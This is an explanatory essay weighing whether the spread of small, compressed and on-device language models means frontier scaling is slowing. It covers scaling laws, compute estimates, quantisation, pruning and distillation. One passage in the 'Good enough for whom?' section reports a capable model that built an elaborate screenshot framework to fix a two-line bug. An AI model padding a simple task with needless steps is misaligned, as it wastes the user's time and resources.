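# Does the spread of compressed and on-device AI models show that frontier scaling is slowing?

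## What does it mean for frontier scaling to slow down?

Frontier scaling is the practice of training each new generation of the most capable general AI models (frontier models) with more computation than the last. Much of the progress in language models since 2020 has come from this practice. Over the same period, developers have learned to build small models that run on a phone or a laptop, and many customers now pay for a cheap model instead of the best one. Some commentators take the popularity of small models as a sign that frontier scaling is slowing. Whether it is one depends largely on what "slowing" means. People apply the word to the size of models, the computation used to train them, their abilities, and the return on computation, often within one argument.

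### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are short words or pieces of words. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and "model size" means how many it has, so a model with "70B" in its name has 70 billion. In training, developers run trillions of tokens of text through the model, compare its prediction for each next token with the token that actually follows, and shift the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. It doesn't change the parameters, and each token of output takes more computation when the model is larger.

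Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used an approximation that has since become standard:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The approximation leaves out some smaller costs, but it reproduces published figures well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a paper from Meta, reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's largest model of 2024. Multiplying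 the first two numbers together and then by six gives the third, though Meta may have calculated its figure the same way.

The formula needs an adjustment for newer mixture-of-experts models. These consist of many sub-networks and use only a few of them for any one token, so N has to count only the active parameters, meaning those used for that token. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the formula this way to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active.

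Parameter counts alone can miss growth in training compute, as two older Meta models show. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), published in July 2023, describes a model whose largest version had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. In April 2024, Meta (2024) released Llama 3 70B, which had the same nominal size but was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP for the older model and 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the newer one, or 7.5 times as much.

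| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion active, 400 billion total | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

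Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, cites the same pair of 70-billion-parameter models as a case where training compute grew but model size did not. This makes commercial sense when a developer expects heavy use and wants each answer to be cheap. The newer generation was also much better. Llama 2 70B scored 68.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while Llama 3.1 70B, which followed Llama 3 70B in July 2024 at the same size, scored 83.6%. However, the first score is from before instruction tuning and the second is from after it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) credits better and more varied data as well as larger training runs.

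The formula covers only this initial training on a body of text. Developers now also spend compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. They also spend it at inference, by letting a model work through long chains of reasoning before it answers (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

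### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its training compute. The form that most people have in mind comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to the results:

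L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so confident wrong predictions raise the loss sharply. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, N, and B/D^b is the extra error from having a limited amount of training data, D. A and B set how large these two errors are, while the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Theory does not determine the five constants, so researchers estimate them from experiments, and their values change with the training data and method.

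These constants are hard to estimate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published figure and found that the original constants fitted it badly, because the fitting procedure had stopped too early and the original authors had then rounded the results. Its own estimates are E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.35, B = 2,085 and b = 0.37.

Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their findings. It had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it outperformed Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, on the same compute budget. With the constants above, the equation gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor and about 0.16 is error that further scaling could remove. Each tenfold increase in compute, divided evenly between size and data, leaves roughly two thirds of the removable error, so the 0.16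 falls to about 0.10 after the first increase and about 0.07 after the second.

The equation predicts only a model's error on text, so developers who want to forecast whether a model can repair a program or draft a contract have to add a step. For Llama 3, Meta first used small training runs, up to 10²² FLOP, to relate compute to the probability that a model assigns to the correct answers on a benchmark (a standard test). It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that probability to the actual score, also using data from the older Llama 2 models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the forecast extrapolated over a more than thousandfold increase in compute and was only slightly too low.

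That is a good result, but only on one well-behaved test. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities if the mix of training data stays the same, but that the curve from loss to ability differs widely between tasks and does not always rise. Changing the data also changes the curve. Sales are even harder to predict from loss because they depend on price, speed, habit and what competitors offer, so a scaling law could hold exactly in a year when nobody bought the largest model.

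### Four meanings of "slowdown"

When somebody says that frontier scaling is slowing, the claim may be any of these:

- Frontier models are gaining parameters more slowly than before, or have stopped gaining them.
- The training compute of frontier models is growing more slowly.
- The capability of frontier models is growing more slowly, as measured by benchmarks or by an index that combines them.
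- Each unit of compute is buying a smaller improvement than the scaling law predicts.

Slower growth in parameters is weak evidence for anything else on the list, as the two Llama models show. Slower growth in training compute is the most literal meaning of a slowdown in frontier scaling, but it doesn't necessarily mean the method is failing. A developer may lack chips, electricity or money, or may hold back a training run for safety reasons. Capability can keep rising during such a slowdown if data and algorithms improve. Its growth can also slow while the scaling law holds perfectly, because compute has stopped growing. Careful trackers therefore keep the measures separate. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI systems, has a dashboard called *Trends in AI* with separate series for training compute and capability. It estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a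 year since 2020.

A shortfall against the scaling law is the most serious of the four claims, because it would mean that the method itself was failing. It is also the claim that people most often confuse with ordinary diminishing returns, which are part of every power law, a formula in which error falls by a constant fraction each time the input grows by a constant factor. Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by only about 5%. They presented this as the regular behaviour of a successful method, and developers built larger models because of such curves.

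The Chinchilla scaling law already predicts diminishing returns from compute. For example, if two tenfold increases in compute reduce removable error from 0.16 to 0.10 and then to 0.07, the second increase helps less than the first, as the law predicts. If the second increase reduces error only to 0.09, the improvement is smaller than the law predicts, and only that shortfall is evidence that something has changed.

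Published criticism of scaling does not always make this distinction. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against training compute and finds that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points. It also reports that frontier models cluster along the predicted trend, so the "wall" it describes is part of that trend rather than a departure from it. The curve levels off near 95%, and scores on a test with a maximum mark must eventually flatten whether or not the models are still improving.

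*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) makes a better argument, based on the resources that scaling requires. It calculates that with an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources, and concludes that progress on such terms is unsustainable. This is a fair warning about budgets, but the calculation uses a formula in which loss can fall to zero. By Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates, 1.82 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 comes from the unpredictability of text, so no amount of compute could halve it. Halving the loss is therefore a poor measure of what extra compute is worth, which has to be judged another way, such as by what a model can do at the lower loss. The exponent has also been small from the beginning, so its size alone cannot show a slowdown.

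*Sub-Scaling Laws* (2025) describes cases in which improvement slows more than the traditional scaling formula predicts, and attributes them mainly to training data that contains too much similar material and a poor division of compute between model size and data. One of its examples is the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Meta, however, reported that the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 were still improving steadily, on a logarithmic scale, at 15 trillion training tokens.

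Part of the disagreement may come from holding model size fixed. When D grows and N does not, the A/N^a term does not shrink, so the ordinary equation already predicts a disappointing return. With the constants above, increasing the training data for a 70-billion-parameter model from 2 to 15 trillion tokens removes about 23% of the removable error. Using the same compute to increase both size and data would have removed about 30%. If a developer accepts the smaller improvement to get a model that is cheaper to run, that choice does not show that scaling has reached a limit.

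A shortfall is also hard to establish because the prediction itself may be wrong. Scaling equations are fitted to a limited range of experiments, and frontier runs lie far outside it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla equation on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. When a large model misses its predicted loss, the reason may simply be that the equation is inaccurate so far beyond the runs it was fitted to. The most convincing test would compare a large run with a forecast made in advance from smaller runs that used the same data and training method, but outsiders seldom have the information needed to do this.

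### Small, cheap, compressed and open

"Small model", like "slowdown", can mean several things. An on-device model runs on the user's own phone or computer. Developers make a compressed model from a larger one by storing each parameter with fewer bits (quantisation), removing parts of the model (pruning) or training a small model on the larger one's outputs (distillation). A cheap model is just one with a low price. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download.

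Some models are several of these at once. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B is open-weight, and at two bytes per parameter it takes up about 2 gigabytes, which a recent phone can hold. It was also partly distilled. *AdditiveLLM* (2025), a study that used Llama 3.2 1B to predict defects in 3D printing, notes that the model's training drew on the outputs of models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Other models fit only one description. Llama 3.1 405B is open-weight, but it needs about 810 gigabytes at the same precision and is suited to a data centre. Quantising a 70-billion-parameter model to four bits would shrink it to about 35 gigabytes, which is still far too large for a phone. OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $10 per million output tokens in late 2024, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4, but its parameters were secret and it ran only on servers. Open-weight downloads therefore don't measure how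 many models are on phones, and spending may shift towards cheap models without involving any on-device models.

A small model can also come from a large training run. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has few enough parameters to run on a good laptop, but ÜberWeb estimates that it took about twice the training compute of Llama 2 70B, a model almost nine times its size.

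## Who reads small models as stagnation, and who reads them as maturity?

In September 2025, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5, The Economist's *Faith in God-like large language models is waning* set out the stagnation reading. The article likened new frontier models to routine phone upgrades and treated the "collective shrug" over GPT-5 as one sign that large models were not living up to their hype. It called companies' adoption of small models "arguably a more important indication".

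Other writers have argued along similar lines from other evidence. Put together, their case is:

1. Each new frontier model improves on the last by less than it used to.
2. Small models can now do much of what only large models could do a year or two ago.
3. Businesses are moving work to small models because they are cheaper and good enough.
4. If the extra ability of the largest models were worth its price, businesses would pay for it.
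5. Building ever larger models has therefore stopped paying, or soon will.

The Economist does not take the final step, and suggests only that cloud companies' spending on data centres for the largest models may be short-sighted. It also does not state the premise about willingness to pay, although the argument depends on it, because otherwise the popularity of small models would be evidence only about small models.

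People who read the spread of small models as maturity agree that these models are good and popular. They think a technology with many kinds of customers will come in many sizes, and that the spread of small models is therefore little evidence of whether the largest models are still improving.

### The evidence for stagnation

The claim that frontier progress has slowed rests mostly on impressions. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues that anyone could see the leaps from GPT-1 to GPT-4, while the step to GPT-5 took careful measurement to detect. TMLS's *Part 2*, a 2026 essay from the organisers of a Toronto machine-learning conference, lists a plateau at the frontier among its more certain claims. But somebody who asks for a recipe won't notice that a model has become better at mathematics,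 so a user's failure to see improvement may be due to the request as much as the model. GPT-5 has also had successors since The Economist wrote about it.

The Economist cites tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, beat a Llama model 40 times its size that Meta had released that April. The comparison is less dramatic than it looks, because the larger model was probably Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them for each token, about twice as many as Nvidia's model has.

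According to the article, the research firm Gartner forecast that corporate demand for specialised models would grow twice as fast in 2025 as demand for large ones, though from a much lower base. The article also quotes David Cox, who heads research on AI models at IBM: "Your HR chatbot doesn't need to know advanced physics." Cox's example is Docling, an IBM tool that uses a model of about 250 million parameters to turn PDFs into usable data. A large model could do the same job, but it would cost too much to be worth using.

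A remark that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made at MIT in April 2023 seems to support the same conclusion: "we're at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models". Meyer (2023), writing in Fortune, took this to mean that ever-bigger models were not the future. But Altman was talking about parameter counts, and he added that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI chief says age of giant AI models is ending*, he compares the focus on parameter counts to chipmakers' race for higher clock speeds, and accepts that the counts may still "trend up". Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival company Cohere, thought the remark came from a technical observation that developers may have made their models larger than necessary. None of this implies that training compute or capability would stop growing.

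Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to run Cohere's research lab, makes the strongest academic version of the argument in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She challenges the belief that more training compute reliably produces a better model, as she did in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her examples include Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. She also plots two years of entries to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and finds that compact models regularly beat their larger predecessors.

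Hooker attributes this pattern to techniques that add little training compute, such as distillation, instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning. She adds that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's loss, and their record on practical tasks is "murky or inconsistent". She argues that if compute has become a less dependable way to improve models, progress will have to come more from inference, synthetic training data and better ways for people to work with AI.

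Hooker's examples are better evidence about parameters than about compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula, not far below that of Llama 2 70B. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute reported training Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Falcon was more than 22 times larger than Llama 3 8B but used only about five times the compute. That Llama 3 8B still beat it is impressive and supports Hooker's point about technique.

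Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using thousands of models from the same leaderboard. For each level of training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period, then checked how many models from the next period scored above it. If better techniques were making compute less relevant, many newer models should have scored above the old boundary.

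On four of the six benchmarks, which mainly test knowledge and reasoning, they did not. The share above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%, though that loose standard would allow twice the expected number. On mathematics the boundary kept rising, so developers were getting more from the same compute. The study also found, as Hooker would expect, that among models with only initial training, those with more compute often scored lower than those with less. After further training, the best scores rose with compute much more consistently. Compute therefore seems to limit what a model can achieve, but a developer can fall well short of that limit, as Falcon's may have done. However, the main comparison covers only open-weight models, and its newer models all date from July 2024 to March 2025. Each test looks only about three months ahead, so the study could have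 missed slower improvements in technique.

A model can also improve as predicted and still disappoint as a product. Bengio and colleagues point out that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although its technical gains were consistent with scaling laws. This is a reason to separate two returns on compute, the reduction in error and the money the developer earns.

### Good enough for whom?

By 2026, some versions of the argument no longer depended on a slowing frontier. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, calls the improvements claimed for new models impressive but doubts that most uses require them. He cites the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to fix a small bug in a user interface. Fable built an elaborate framework for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable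 tools would have done the job better.

He also cites reports that open-weight models on modest consumer hardware are approaching the usefulness of late-2025 frontier models as coding assistants. Since the cost of training frontier models is rising about fivefold a year, he suggests that developers might do better to shrink models that are already good enough. Frontier models could keep improving at the same rate and still not be worth their rising cost to most users.

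The investor Tomasz Tunguz reaches a similar view from sales figures. In *Model release exhaustion* (August 2026), he predicted that each new state-of-the-art release would win less of the market than the one before. In his figures, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of Anthropic's tokens a month after launch, but 11% of spending on Anthropic's models, so a minority of customers were paying well above the average price for the best model available. Tunguz has a stake in the outcome too, because many of the companies he invests in build on smaller models.

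In Fast Company's *The era of good enough AI has arrived* (May 2026), Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, replies that cheap and adequate AI creates new users and habits, which eventually produce demand "that only the frontier can satisfy". Somebody who starts by asking for summaries may later want a model to run a whole project. This forecast of user behaviour is plausible, but the article includes no measurement of how many users make that shift.

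The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says frontier developers have only a few months after a release to make their finances work before the model is no longer at the frontier, competitors arrive and margins shrink. A sceptic can take this as proof that the frontier is a poor business. It also gives developers a strong reason to keep building better models, because a company that stopped would soon be selling a product that others offer for less.

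### The evidence for maturity

The Economist's own article contains much of the case for maturity. An unnamed venture capitalist tells the magazine that a flight from San Francisco to Beijing may need a Boeing 777 but a flight to Los Angeles does not. GPT-5 contains models of different sizes and chooses between them based on how difficult the request is. Apple handles some tasks on the iPhone and sends harder ones to the cloud. In each case, a small model does the routine work and a larger one remains available for the rest.

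Belcak and colleagues' *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia's research arm, describes this division of labour in detail. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, often by operating other software. Many steps are narrow and repetitive, such as extracting a date from a document or choosing which tool to use. The paper argues that small models can do most of these. It defines a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds quickly enough for a single user. In 2025, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters met this definition.

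One reason is that, by the paper's estimate, running a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Another is that when a program has to read the output, a model that always uses one exact format is more useful than a versatile one that occasionally uses the wrong format.

The proposed method for switching starts with an agent that runs on a large model. A developer records the agent's calls to that model, collects 10,000 to 100,000 examples, groups them into recurring tasks and gives a small model extra training on each task. Sometimes the small model learns by distillation from the large one. The large model still handles open-ended reasoning and conversation.

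An obvious objection is that scaling laws suggest a large model should beat a small one of the same generation at any language task. Belcak and colleagues don't dispute scaling laws, which they say "remain observed", but they reply that scaling studies usually keep the model's design fixed and leave out specialised training, and that agents break hard problems into easy pieces anyway. They also concede that it is unclear which approach costs less, because one large model shared by many customers is easier to keep in constant use than a collection of specialised ones.

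One of their examples shows how small models can improve while large ones keep a lead. SmolLM2, a family of models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier, but it matched models of its own time only up to 14 billion parameters.

The Economist presented this paper as a challenge to the investment in cloud data centres, but the division of labour the paper describes could develop whether frontier progress is fast or slow. Kari Briski, a senior Nvidia executive, told the magazine that the paper did not represent the company's strategy. She said customers want models of all sizes, and that advancing the frontier also makes large models better teachers for small ones. Nvidia sells chips for both large and small models, so it would benefit if she were right.

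Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, had described this teaching relationship in July 2024, in a post that Willison reproduced on his blog. Current models are so large, Karpathy wrote, because their training makes them memorise the internet, including obscure facts and meaningless strings of characters. Examples of good reasoning are mixed in with this material, but a large model can help rewrite the data in a cleaner form, so that a smaller model can learn the reasoning with less to memorise. He concluded that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller". He called this a "staircase of improvement", in which one model helps produce training data for the next. According to The Decoder's *AI models might need to scale down to scale up again*, he expected it to lead to very small models that think well and reliably.

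If Karpathy is right, a good small model is partly a product of frontier scaling, so its success is poor evidence that scaling has failed. Belcak and colleagues' examples include DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of small reasoning models trained on samples from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Yet this shows only that small models need some large model as a teacher. Developers could keep distilling from existing large models, at least until the small models had learned most of what they could from them.

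The staircase may also have limits. The newsletter AI Snake Oil discusses a related method, in which a slow, expensive system generates training data for a fast, cheap one. This worked well in Go, which is a self-contained environment, and may work for writing code. The newsletter describes such cases as likely exceptions, because open-ended tasks such as translation lack those conditions.

A varied market can explain why small models are popular whether the frontier is advancing or has stopped, which weakens the argument from product ranges. Washing machines, for example, also come in many sizes and at many prices, and nobody takes that as a sign of rapid progress.

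### Clock speeds, mainframes and aircraft

Altman's comparison with clock speeds is useful because we know how that history turned out. For years, chipmakers advertised processors by clock speed, the number of cycles they completed each second. Clock speeds stopped rising rapidly in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers began putting several processing cores on each chip instead, and the best processors continued to improve. The Decoder summarises Altman as saying that phone chips are now far more powerful than those earlier processors, although hardly anyone cares about their clock speed.

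This supports the maturity reading only for parameters. The closer equivalent of training compute is the number of transistors on a chip, which Moore's law described as doubling about every two years for the same price. Asterisk, a magazine, notes that Moore's law has already stalled or is approaching physical limits, depending on the measure of performance. MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism* recalls a joke by Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. The joke is a fair warning against declaring a trend over too early, but failed predictions of its end don't mean it will last forever.

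Mainframes, the large central computers that once dominated business computing, fit the stagnation reading better. Minicomputers and then personal computers took over much of their routine work. IBM still sells mainframes and banks still rely on them, but most of the industry's growth moved elsewhere. Supercomputers and data centres kept growing, however, so whether the top of the market stagnated depends on whether it includes them. The comparison also fails in an important respect, because many small language models are trained using a larger one, and personal computers did not depend on the latest mainframe in this way.

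Raffel prefers an analogy with aircraft. In the 1960s, Boeing treated the 747 as secondary to its plans for a supersonic airliner, since planes had been getting faster for decades. Sixty years later, airliners still resemble the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the expense and the noise. Customers would not pay for more speed, and the stagnation argument needs the same to be true of AI improvements. But supersonic flight remained expensive, while a given level of AI ability quickly becomes cheaper. Raffel himself cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, so an ability that few customers can afford this year may be an ordinary product two years later.

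### Where the two readings disagree on the facts

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that diminishing returns will bring models with modest compute budgets close to the frontier. It extends the argument to inference, assuming that a developer can halve inference compute and compensate by doubling training compute, but allows that inference may work differently.

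A follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), compares the frontier with a hypothetical cheaper model that matched it at GPT-4 and has improved more slowly since. It considers each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working hours, that the model completes 50% of the time, and its chance of success on tasks of a fixed length. If the frontier model's horizon grows from 16 hours to 64 while the cheaper model's grows from 4 to 8, the gap widens from 12 hours to 56. On one-hour tasks, however, both models approach a perfect score, so the gap almost disappears. An office with only one-hour tasks would therefore see the cheaper model catching up, even as it fell behind on week-long projects.

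Other disagreements are about facts that evidence could settle:

| Question | Stagnation reading | Maturity reading |
|---|---|---|
| Is the training compute of frontier models still growing quickly? | Growth is slowing or soon will | Growth continues, even where parameter counts don't show it |
| Is frontier capability still improving quickly? | Each generation adds less | Gains continue on hard tasks that most users never set |
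| Are small models closing the gap with the frontier of the same date? | Yes, on the work that matters to buyers | They match older frontier models while the newest stay ahead |
| Can small models keep improving without new, larger teachers? | Yes, through better data and techniques | Only for a while |
| Do cheap models replace the use of frontier models? | They take work and revenue away | They mostly add new uses, some of which lead back to the frontier |
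| Does the extra capability earn back what it costs to train? | Not for most customers | Yes, because difficult work is worth a high price |

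## How is a model made small enough for a phone, and what is lost?

How much small models depend on larger ones is determined by how developers make them. On a phone, the main constraint is memory. To generate each token, the phone has to read every active parameter from memory. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), a post by a startup that compresses models, says that an iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets an app use only about 6 GB for a model. That space also has to hold data the model stores about the text it has already processed, which grows as a conversation gets longer. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, this leaves room for fewer than 3 billion parameters.

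Developers fit more ability into this space by quantisation, pruning and distillation, and they often combine all three.

### Quantisation

A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. To quantise a model, software divides its parameters into small groups and gives each group a shared scale. Suppose a group contains 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04, and the scale is 0.1. Dividing by the scale and rounding gives 7, −3, 1 and 0. The software stores these whole numbers in four bits each, along with the scale. When the model runs, the phone multiplies the whole numbers by the scale and gets 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. Rounding has slightly changed two of the original values and turned 0.04 into zero.

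Quantising a model to four bits usually does modest damage, and further training can repair some of it. Liquid AI, which makes models for phones and laptops, does this by training the quantised copy to match the full-precision original. It reports that four of its models, with 230 million to 2.6 billion parameters, keep about 97% of their original average scores at four bits.

PrismML went much further with Bonsai 27B, released in July 2026. It took Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and reduced each parameter of the language network to either −1 or +1, which takes one bit. The name of the file format in PrismML's *Bonsai 27B gguf* suggests that each group of 128 parameters also shares a 16-bit scale. That adds 16/128, or 0.125 bits per parameter, for a total of 1.125. At 1.125 bits each, 27 billion parameters take up about 3.8 GB. PrismML also made a "ternary" version, in which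 each parameter is −1, 0 or +1. Storing one of three values takes at least 1.585 bits, and adding the scale brings that to 1.71.

| Version of Qwen3.6 27B | Bits per parameter | Calculated size | Stated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 16 | 54 GB | 54 GB |
| Conventional "4-bit" version | 5.2 | 17.6 GB | 18 GB |
| Ternary Bonsai | 1.71 | 5.8 GB | 5.9 GB |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.125 | 3.8 GB | 3.9 GB |

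The "4-bit" version is larger than its label implies because such versions keep the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision, as Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* explains. The ternary version can also be larger in practice than its theoretical size. One ternary file that PrismML distributes is about 7.2 GB, the size expected if each parameter takes up two whole bits plus its share of the scale. Only the 1-bit version fits comfortably on a phone.

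In PrismML's own tests, the average score over 15 benchmarks falls from 85.0 at full precision to 80.5 for the ternary version and 76.1 for the 1-bit version. PrismML describes this as retaining 95% and 90% of the original. The 1-bit model misses 23.9% of the available marks, about 60% more than the 15.0% missed at full precision. The loss is uneven. Mathematics drops only from 95.3 to 91.7, but operating software tools drops from 80.0 to 66.0 and vision from 72.6 to 59.6. PrismML writes that tool calling stays "within a few points of full precision", which is hard to reconcile with a 14-point loss in the version meant for phones.

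According to Neurohive, the tests behind these scores ran on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, and PrismML let the model reason at length before answering. On an iPhone 17 Pro Max, the 1-bit model produces only about 11 tokens a second, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take about three minutes.

There is little evidence from outside PrismML. In the discussions attached to PrismML's *Bonsai-27B-gguf*, one user calls the 1-bit version "phenomenal", while another reports that the ternary version's Russian has badly deteriorated and that it slips into English. None of PrismML's 15 benchmarks tests Russian, so both users could be right. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* scores models from PrismML and other developers, but it tests only versions at four bits or fewer, so its results cannot show how much a model lost when it was compressed from 16 bits.

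MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Apple has held meetings with PrismML about running larger models on iPhones. Apple's most capable on-device model already has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. This mixture-of-experts approach reduces the computation needed for each token, but the phone still has to store all 20 billion parameters.

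### Pruning

Pruning removes parameters from the model. Software estimates how much each part of the model contributes, for example by measuring how much the error rises without it, and deletes the parts that contribute least. Removing scattered parameters does little to speed up a model on ordinary chips, so developers often remove whole neurons or layers.

The pruned model then needs more training to recover. In its experiments, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) followed the common practice of pruning a copy of a model to the desired size, then training the copy to imitate the original. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B from Llama 3.1 8B in a similar way. These two models are now standard for testing phones. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that publishes hardware benchmarks, chose them and the 8-billion-parameter original for the first language-model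 tests in its Android benchmark.

### What a student learns from its teacher

In ordinary training, a model learns from the one token that actually came next. After "The capital of Australia is", the text supplies only "Canberra". A teacher model supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It might give 90% to Canberra, 6% to Sydney and almost nothing to "banana", so the student also learns which wrong answers are reasonable. For each token, the student's loss is:

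loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, where p(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(a) is the student's. If p is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the others, the formula becomes the ordinary training loss. Developers usually cannot see a closed model's probabilities, but they can train the student on the teacher's written answers instead.

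*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled study of distillation. The researchers, working mainly at Apple, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They could predict a student's loss to within about 1% from its size, the number of tokens it trained on, and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's loss.

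The paper's main result is that distillation beats ordinary training only if a suitable teacher already exists or the developer has other uses for one, and only if the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Given enough data or compute, ordinary training always catches up. Distillation therefore reaches a given quality with less training of the student, but it doesn't raise the limit on what a model of that size can learn about predicting text.

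The costs show why an existing teacher matters so much. In simplified form, the total compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens, and N_T and D_T are the teacher's. The three terms are the compute for training the student, running the teacher to produce its probabilities, and training the teacher. For a student with 2 billion parameters and a teacher with 20 billion, each trained on 10 trillion tokens, training the student takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, running the teacher takes 4 × 10²³, and training the teacher takes 1.2 × 10²⁴. A developer who trained the teacher only for this student would use about 14 times as much compute as ordinary training of the student on the same number of tokens. A company that already has the teacher for its cloud service avoids the largest term, and it can store the teacher's outputs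 and reuse them for several students.

Developers of several well-known small models have reported using larger models as teachers. Google distilled Gemma 2 2B and 9B from a model with 27 billion parameters, and Meta also used larger models to train Llama 3.2 1B. These small models date from 2024, and their teachers were far smaller than the frontier models of the time. Busbridge and colleagues also list Apple's models among those that have benefited from distillation.

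A moderately capable teacher may even be better than a stronger one. In experiments, improving the teacher helped the student up to a point, then made the student worse. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap. As the teacher improved, its predictions became harder for a weak student to imitate.

### If teachers stopped improving

If frontier models stopped improving, small models would still get better for a while, because developers could go on distilling from existing teachers. The capacity gap suggests that, for predicting text, the best teacher for a phone-sized student may already exist. Progress in small models is therefore poor evidence that frontier models are still improving.

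Distillation would probably reach a limit sooner for harder skills. Developers often train small reasoning models on a larger model's worked solutions, and a teacher can't supply solutions to problems it can't solve. The experiments by Busbridge and colleagues measured how well models predict English web text, so they don't show how much a student gains from a teacher that is better at, say, long programming tasks.

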